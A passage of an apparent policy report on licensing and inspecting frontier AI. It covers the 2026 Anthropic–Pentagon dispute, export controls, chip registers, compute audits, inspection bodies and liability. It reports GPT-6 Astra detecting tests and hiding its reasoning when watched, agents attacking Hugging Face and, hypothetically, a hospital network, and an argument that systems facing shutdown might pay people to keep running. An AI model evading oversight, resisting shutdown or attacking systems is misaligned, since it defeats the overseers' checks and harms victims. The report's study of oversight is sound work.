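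A system might also claim to own itself. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, so a system there cannot hold property in its own name. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They reason that a system has little to lose by fighting people who can switch it off or exploit it at will, and that being able to trade would give it a reason to keep the peace. They assume that the systems have lasting goals of their own. Such rights would also conflict with a licence that sets a date for erasing the weights, because a system could pay people to help keep it running.

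## What has happened when a government and an AI company disagreed over control?

The United States had no licensing law for AI in 2026. When its government and an AI company disagreed over a system that year, they relied on purchase contracts, informal requests and laws Congress had written for other purposes. Anthropic fought the Pentagon over what the military could do with its Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to deal with the Trump administration over when the public could use new models.

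### Two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

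Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that once the company delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see how they used the model, change it or shut it down. To update a model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before anyone used it. The Pentagon and its contractors therefore physically controlled the copies in use, while Anthropic decided how the next version would behave.

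In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic expected the military to call the company in real time for permission. In Grossman and Hart's terms, whoever answered that call would hold the residual control right. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object to making such a call. However, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its terms of use.

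On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

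### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
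| First ruling | The judge blocked the designation on 26 March | The court refused to block it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The government changed its argument during the California case. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a later version. Judge Lin pointed out that many suppliers could do the same with an update. The only difference she found was that Anthropic had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public.

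The judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not an open argument about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules required a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by the usual procedures.

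In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the Act requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

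The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean, and the Washington majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But the courts disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Judge Lin found retaliation, while the Washington majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, as the war against Iran began within days of the dispute.

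The law firm, which is critical of the ruling, asks whether "manipulate" extends so far that a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it would cut off service over unpaid bills. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress had described different threats when it wrote the Act.

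On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the court to grant this one because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

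Neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions but is now removing it. Anthropic kept its two bans but may lose its military business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as still in force, despite the company's victory in California. Other federal agencies may use Claude.

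### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The second dispute began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company briefed officials at several agencies before giving access to anyone outside the company. The National Security Agency reportedly began using the model while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

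On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes a clause in the order that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic had to withdraw public access to both.

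The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written before the Trump administration took office, explains that US export rules define "export" very broadly. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count, and so can posting non-public data on the internet. A company that offers a model to anyone with an account cannot easily keep foreign users out, which may be why the controls ended access for everybody, including customers in the United States.

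Export law also lets the Commerce Department quickly require a company to get a licence for a particular action, by sending it an "is informed" letter rather than first writing a rule for the whole industry. But the rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions. The government therefore has more power over a company that keeps its weights private than over one that has released them, even though nobody can recall published weights.

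The government used the law to stop Anthropic from offering the models to the public, without taking the weights. In the Pentagon dispute, the government and its contractors had copies of the company's models in their own systems, yet the government still penalised Anthropic over terms that the company could not physically enforce. Holding the weights settled neither dispute. It mattered more that Anthropic has staff, customers and bank accounts in the United States and obeys American law, whereas someone who had stolen a copy of Mythos would have ignored the Commerce Department.

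### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said that the government had asked for the limited preview and knew which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI was working towards general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

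The delay lasted twelve days, which matters more for an AI model than for a drug or a reactor because AI companies have much less time to sell a new product. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period were four months and sales were even, a twelve-day delay would cost a developer a tenth of that period's income. OpenAI probably lost less, because it could still sell to its preview partners.

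In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. According to the Center for American Progress, the framework covers frontier models. A model can lose that status when other companies build better ones, so it could fall outside the framework without becoming any safer.

| Event | What the two sides disputed | Legal power | Who held the weights in use | Result |
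|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation, March | Running Claude for any lawful purpose, and what later versions would refuse | Two supply chain laws | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic kept its terms, and the Pentagon may exclude its products |
| Export controls, June | Offering Fable and Mythos to the public | Export rules | Anthropic | The government ended public access |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | The release date and the first users | None, only a request | OpenAI | Twelve days of limited access, then approval |
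| Framework, August | The conditions for future releases | The June order, which disclaims licensing | The makers | The government set the conditions in private |

### Powers the government already had

The government had other powers that it did not use in these disputes. The Defense Production Act allows it to demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, the security of model weights and safety tests, but President Trump later revoked Biden's order. The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the President's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that competing developers could use such an agreement to set a pace for larger training runs.

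In theory, the Act could support something closer to a licence. The President can allocate scarce materials for national defence, so the government could try to supply AI chips only to companies that met its conditions. This would resemble the annual rationing of nuclear fuel under the 1954 law. But no president has allocated materials this way since the end of the Cold War, and the memorandum calls the idea unprecedentedly aggressive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a milder part of the Act to have its orders for masks and ventilators filled first.

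The Act also poorly suits what the Pentagon wanted in February. It can make a company fill the government's order first, but a model that has learned to refuse certain tasks would need retraining before it performed them. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could compel a company to retrain a model.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing without a vote in Congress. It says the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank fears that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a model whose maker competes with a company in which his family has invested. It does not claim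 that either has happened.

Ball had predicted this when President Trump signed the June order. In late June he wrote that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI received approval within two weeks, a month before the administration finished its framework. But the early approval supports his larger complaint, because the government cleared GPT-5.6 without a finished standard, and other companies could not tell what they had to do to get the same result.

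OpenAI's case is weaker evidence of licensing than Anthropic's. The company was legally free to refuse the request, and its statement described the preview as part of its continuing cooperation with the government. The Center for American Progress infers that the company was afraid, which is plausible but unproven. The administration had also restricted only the release of models, not their training or internal use, so even on its critics' account it had created something like a licence to deploy models, not to develop them.

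The first argument for the government is that the model was dangerous. Ball calls the security concerns serious, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. Anthropic's own security tests, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, support those concerns. The government also had no law designed for such a model, and the Institute for Law & AI had warned that new legislation could be months or years away. The government cannot wait for Congress to act before responding to a public release if the model can help its users break into hospitals or power companies.

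In the Pentagon dispute, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It argued that officials who answer to the President and the voters should decide how the country fights. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a good reason for the military to avoid depending on such a supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from buying the company's products for unrelated work. The government conceded in California that Hegseth had no authority for that part of his announcement.

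Urgency is a better justification for quick action in June than for secrecy in August. A government may need to hide how it tests a model for hacking ability, because the details could help attackers or let a developer prepare for the test. It could still publish the level of risk it will accept, how long it will take to decide and how a company can appeal. Ball also doubted that officials had enough expertise to write a good standard. The government's AI testing centre had been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis, and its new director had lost the job within days. If the standard had been published, outsiders could have checked it for mistakes.

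### What a written licence would change

The Pentagon already had written terms with Anthropic, but the terms failed because the Pentagon wanted different ones and had the power to punish Anthropic for refusing. A federation's licence would therefore need a fixed procedure for changing its conditions, and changes should normally apply only to new systems. Otherwise, a company could agree to one set of permitted uses, spend a year building a system and then face a demand to allow different uses.

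A research-only licence would also have to specify whether military research counts as research. If it does not, a member state's defence ministry could not use a licensed system, and the state might leave the federation to get a system for military use. If it does, the licence should name the permitted projects, because permission for "all lawful uses" would cover nearly anything a military laboratory wanted to do.

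A licensing body would probably require makers to train their systems to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions on making a biological weapon. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse tasks can become a supply chain risk if the government thinks it needs those tasks done. A maker might therefore lose its government customers for following the federation's licence. The federation could prevent this by forbidding member states to penalise a maker for restrictions its licence requires.

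The licence should list the grounds for suspending a system and the conditions for restarting it, and the licensing body should have to decide by a fixed date. Companies could plan more easily for a known wait of 30 days than for an unknown one, even if it turned out to last only twelve. The official who suspends a system should not also be negotiating to buy it, as Michael was. However, officials in June could respond to abilities that nobody had listed in advance, and a licence with a closed list of grounds might have forced them to wait for an amendment. Allowing a short emergency suspension, followed by a court hearing, would keep most of that flexibility.

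These events provide only limited evidence of how any such rules would work. They took place over ten months under one administration, which was already in a bitter dispute with the company it treated most harshly. The country was at war for part of that time, and the D.C. Circuit gave the war considerable weight when it declined to interfere. Both companies obeyed or went to court. Neither moved its weights abroad, published them in protest or continued a forbidden release, so nobody knows how well the government could have enforced its decisions against a company that defied them.

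No other government had a say when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, and users in allied countries lost access. In a federation, a member state that kept its own export controls could block a licensed system from reaching laboratories in the other five, even if the licensing body had approved the transfer. The founding treaty would have to require members to give up such controls on licensed systems inside the federation, or at least let the licensing body overrule them.

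## Who would inspect the makers, and what could they verify?

An inspector working for the invented federation would have two jobs. The first would be to make sure nobody in the six states builds a system without a licence, mostly by accounting for chips. The second would be to make sure the three makers keep their systems within the conditions of their licences, by watching what staff and AI agents do with them.

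### Registering chips and data centres

Inspectors could count chips more easily than AI systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that they can measure computing power by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work.

Manufacturers would enter the serial number and buyer of every AI chip in a register kept by the licensing body. The buyer would declare the data centre where it installed the chip, and anyone who resold or scrapped a chip would report that too. Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare the chips in the racks with the register. Chips that companies bought before the register began would be harder to trace, and Plan A depends on tracing nearly all of them.

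Inspectors who know where the chips are would also need to know who is using them. Chinese companies get roughly a fifth of China's AI compute by renting chips abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The department treats a data centre as a possible violator if its operator won't answer questions about customers. ChinaTalk was unsure whether the department would enforce the rule, which did not cover data centres inside the United States. A federation would need the same customer checks in its member countries, because an unlicensed maker could rent chips from a respectable cloud company there.

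Today's chips are of little help to an inspector. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that a manufacturer can no longer track a chip after shipping it. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed halting frontier training for perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips that run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the group, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could even be set to run only approved models. In the invented federation, most laboratories could use chips like these and inspectors could concentrate on the smaller stock that can train models, though the training chips already in use would last for years.

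### How small a hidden training run could be

Suppose that companies in the six states own the equivalent of 2 million H100s and the register covers 99 per cent of them. The unregistered 1 per cent, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days at full speed.

| H100s missing from the register | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
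| 100 | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 760 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Real training runs usually reach between a third and a half of full speed, so these times should be doubled or tripled. Even then, 20,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations within six months. A hundred chips would need most of a year to exceed MAGIC's proposed limit of 10^24 operations.

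The size of training run that matters also shrinks as algorithms improve, from 10^26 to about 10^25 operations in two years if efficiency triples each year. A much smaller run could matter if it started from the weights of a licensed system. No register of chips is detailed enough to detect such a run, so the licensing body also has to control where the weights go.

Inspectors are more likely to detect a large site from outside than a small one. With cooling, 20,000 H100s draw roughly 28 megawatts, enough for a small town, and an electricity company would know about the connection. 760 H100s need about one megawatt, which is normal for a factory.

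### Auditing how makers use their chips

Registered chips need checking too, since a maker could train an unlicensed system in a declared data centre. Larsen and Dean's cap on capability work depends on knowing how companies use their compute. They set out a procedure for checking this, which produces what they call a verified compute allocation disclosure.

A maker would begin by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For research and development, the log would also record the person responsible, the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs the job started. These links would let an auditor trace a job back to a person when agents launch much of the work. For customers' use, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether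 any of that text was later used in training. The maker would also keep transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid it.

Next, the maker would convert hours on different chips into a common unit. If a newer chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100-hours. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The maker would estimate separately how much of its compute sat idle, including spares, broken machines and racks it had not yet switched on. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7 per cent is idle.

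The maker would then publish the totals, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about thirty projects from the permitted category, chosen at random but weighted by compute, so a project that used ten times as much compute would be about ten times as likely to appear. Larsen and Dean want the report to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and moving later to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect a chief executive who faced such penalties to order thorough internal checks before signing the report.

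Sampling gives outsiders a fair chance of noticing a mislabelled project. If such projects used 1 per cent of the compute in the permitted category, one sample of thirty would include at least one of them about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^30). Over a year of fortnightly reports, the maker would almost certainly have to describe one, but readers could recognise it only if the description were honest enough.

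Finally, an independent auditor would verify the report. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate, since no company has tried the procedure at scale, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

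If the 6 per cent refers to all of a company's compute, a company that reported capability work at the 15 per cent cap might really be using 21 per cent. That would weaken the cap but not make it pointless. An error of the same size is more serious for a limit on the number of systems, because in a company with 500,000 H100s it would amount to 30,000 chips, more than enough for an extra system.

The licensing body would therefore need to check individual training jobs as well as totals. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reaches the same conclusion about international agreements, arguing that figures such as total training operations reveal too little to rule out secret development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that enforcing even a simple rule requiring approval before training takes a full audit. A maker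 could mislead auditors about the chips they can see, or use chips hidden from them.

Makers will object that job records contain trade secrets. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes how an inspector could check the records without seeing them. Devices on the data centre's network would capture evidence of each job. The maker would keep each file of evidence and send the inspector only its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing the file later would produce a different hash. Months afterwards, the inspector could pick some hashes at random, and the maker would have to load the matching files into a sealed computer that both sides trusted. The computer would give the inspector only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the job exceeded its licensed size.

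This technology is not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A federation would have an easier task than two rival powers because it could make access to data centres a condition of the licence. Inspectors could start with ordinary logs and visits, then adopt the sealed computer once engineers had tested it.

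### Watching a licensed system

What inspectors can learn about a licensed system depends heavily on their access. An inspector who can only send it questions sees only its answers. One who has the weights can examine the system's internal calculations and fine-tune it to find abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Inspectors can learn why the maker made its choices from training records, code and conversations with staff.

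Embedded evaluators would have most of this access all the time. In Lifland and colleagues' proposals, they would work much like privileged employees and could interview staff in private. An embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 not to stop the suspicious activity that preceded the Hugging Face attack, while an annual inspector would probably never have heard of that decision. But one evaluator cannot read the output of thousands of agents and would have to rely on AI tools, as METR did afterwards.

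Few organisations can supply suitable inspectors. The summary of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion of who should get access to the companies' internal chat, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". The speakers also considered a kind of jury duty for AI researchers. A federation might similarly require each maker to release some staff every year to inspect its competitors, but it would first have to decide how to protect trade secrets.

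Tests at fixed points are easier to repeat and compare, but a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that account is right, a test result has little value unless someone has the power to block a release when the result is unclear.

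Astra's testers were preparing for a release, but a research-only scheme has no releases. The licence would therefore have to require tests before the maker first uses a system internally and again before it gives the system new tools.

Incident reports cover what happens between tests, but a maker can report only what it has noticed. The victim of an attack by OpenAI's agents noticed it before OpenAI did, so the licensing body should also take reports from victims and protect employees who report incidents.

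| Method | What inspectors learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff decisions, logs and experiments as they happen | Work at other sites, or in logs too large to read |
| Tests at fixed points | What the system can do on chosen tasks | Behaviour that changes when the system recognises a test |
| Incident reports | Failures that the maker has noticed | Failures that nobody noticed or that staff kept quiet |

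### A federal agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release, but only on the basis of those risks and with protections against political favouritism. The tests would be run either by an agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

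Aviation regulators can hold an aircraft to a numerical safety standard, which Lifland and colleagues give as no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and decades of flights help them judge whether a design meets it. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Aviation also shows how an agency can come to depend on the companies it inspects. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the power to stop an unsafe product, but it used it only after both crashes, when it grounded the model in the United States for 20 months.

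The immediate problem is funding. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could grow into an inspection agency, but ChinaTalk mentions only $10 million for it. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for 20 specialists for a year.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July that would keep the testing outside government. According to the news site TechCentral, it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. AI companies would pay for it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

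At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, any frontier model sold in the United States would later have to pass them, wherever it was made. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan within a day, and Musk called it a good starting point.

FINRA is powerful because US law requires most stockbrokers to join, and a broker that it expels loses its business. A voluntary body could not threaten companies in this way. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable international bodies worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. The government would also keep its export controls, so a company could pass every test and still have to withdraw its model.

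Funding the inspectors would be a bigger problem in the invented federation than in the United States. With only three makers, each would supply about a third of the inspection budget, and a maker that disliked its inspectors could severely weaken them by refusing to pay. A compulsory fee, fixed by law several years ahead, would reduce the makers' influence.

### Private auditors with public accreditation

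*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how private auditors might do part of the inspection work. The blueprint would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

ARI distinguishes between auditing whether a company follows its own published safety framework and auditing whether that framework is good enough. The distinction is useful because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Under ARI's approach, private auditors could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy, since that decision shapes the next set of rules.

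State laws have mostly focused on what companies must publish. Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026, as transparency legislation, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. ARI objects that state laws requiring companies to publish frameworks do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first because no healthy market of AI auditors exists. They would include a standing team at each company, like the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks. Once enough accredited auditors were available for a given risk, each company would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the company would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. Government examiners would do some of the work in every phase, partly so they could check the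 auditors' results.

Each company has an assigned auditor because it chooses and pays the other one. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for other services the year before. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and is a model for ARI's scheme. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) gives the auditors' own argument that careful firms need rules to protect them from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly.

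In an emergency, ARI would let named senior officials stop a company from training, internally using or releasing an AI system. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

| Design | Who pays | Who tests | Independence from makers | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
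| Amodei's agency | Not settled | Agency staff or authorised private bodies | The government makes the final decision | The government can block or reverse a release |
| Hassabis's standards body | AI companies | The body's technical staff | Independent experts hold most board seats | None at first, then a bar on US release |
| ARI's accredited auditors | The government at first | Government examiners, with private auditors later | The government assigns one of two auditors | Emergency orders for training, internal use or release |

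ARI's design fits a research-only federation best because it covers systems that never leave their maker, whereas Hassabis's reviews happen before a release and Amodei's power to block applies to deployment. The licensing body should employ its own examiners from the start and recruit them from several member states, so that no government inspects its own national champion alone. Three makers are too few to support a competitive audit market, though private laboratories could run specialised tests if the licensing body selected and paid them.

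### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of protection, in which each company would have internal controls on its models, a team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

The accord does not legally bind any company to adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with foreign investors notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt them, whereas an enforceable agreement would state what each company "will" do. The accord's only firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

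The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the commitments explicit and thinks the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. The wording makes that harder than Cato suggests, because a company that says it believes it should hire an auditor has not clearly promised to hire one. Cato also welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, an arrangement that ARI's assigned auditor is meant to correct.

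But Cato has its own doubts about the accord, which does not state who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what penalties the government may impose. Nor does it bind companies that didn't sign. A federation could reasonably make the four layers a first condition of a licence, provided that the licensing body appointed the auditor and received the full report.

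### Proposals before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would make the main duties in the California and New York laws federal, including safety frameworks, incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it also contains an emergency power to shut systems down and a licensing scheme for companies above very high thresholds of revenue and AI spending, though he had not yet studied the whole bill. His main worry was that enforcement would depend on a new under secretary of commerce. If that official did nothing, nobody else could act, because the bill would permanently override state law.

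The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further. Anthropic's draft gives outside evaluators a larger role but leaves a judge to decide whether to block a model. Any bill not passed by the time the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The new Congress will be more favourable to AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, doubts that a bill strict enough to slow AI down could get that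 many Republican votes.

He expects more from narrower measures. Both parties might support stronger security for model weights, and perhaps whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. Congress could also fund CAISI through a spending bill that a president would find hard to veto. Committees could question company staff under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using. This would be a crude substitute for an audit, but it wouldn't require a new law or the president's signature.

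## Who answers for harm, and who supervises the licensing body?

Suppose a chemist at a university in one member state asks a licensed system to collect data on solvents. A maker in a second state trained the system, and a data-centre company runs it in a third. The system's agents, searching for unpublished results, break into a hospital network in a fourth state. The hospital loses its records for three weeks, patients die, and the losses reach €3 billion.

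The hospital could sue several parties, but each has a good defence. The maker followed its licence and did not choose the task. The chemist could not inspect the weights and asked for nothing illegal. The data-centre company supplied chips and electricity. The third state allowed the data centre to operate, and the federation's licensing body approved the project. However, courts often cannot hear claims against governments and international bodies. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital must prove that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the break-in. If nobody was careless, or nobody can reconstruct what the agents did, the hospital bears the loss.

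Even if the hospital wins, it may not be paid in full. If the maker has €1 billion and the university has €50 million of insurance, the hospital is still nearly €2 billion short. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". A company in that position has less reason to be careful, because any loss above its assets falls on someone else.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would make the hospital's case easier. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face negligence claims and also strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A user who substantially modified a system would count as a developer. If the original developer and the user both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either. A university that had fine-tuned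 the system might then owe the hospital €3 billion for a small part in the accident, so few universities would take the risk.

### Whether a licence is a defence

Obeying a licence usually helps a company show that it took care, but does not automatically protect it from lawsuits. Kerr-McGee had a federal licence for its plutonium plant in Oklahoma, where a worker, Karen Silkwood, became contaminated. After she died in a car crash, her estate sued, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that federal safety regulation did not bar such an award.

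A legislature can decide that a regulator's approval protects a company from some lawsuits. The US federal law on medical devices overrides state requirements that differ from its own, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this prevented a patient from suing over the design of a catheter that regulators had approved. A federation's founding treaty should therefore state how a licence affects a company's liability.

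An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield AI developers from liability for harm if they had published safety and transparency reports, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Under this rule, the maker in the example would owe the hospital nothing for ordinary carelessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

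California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer that failed to do so.

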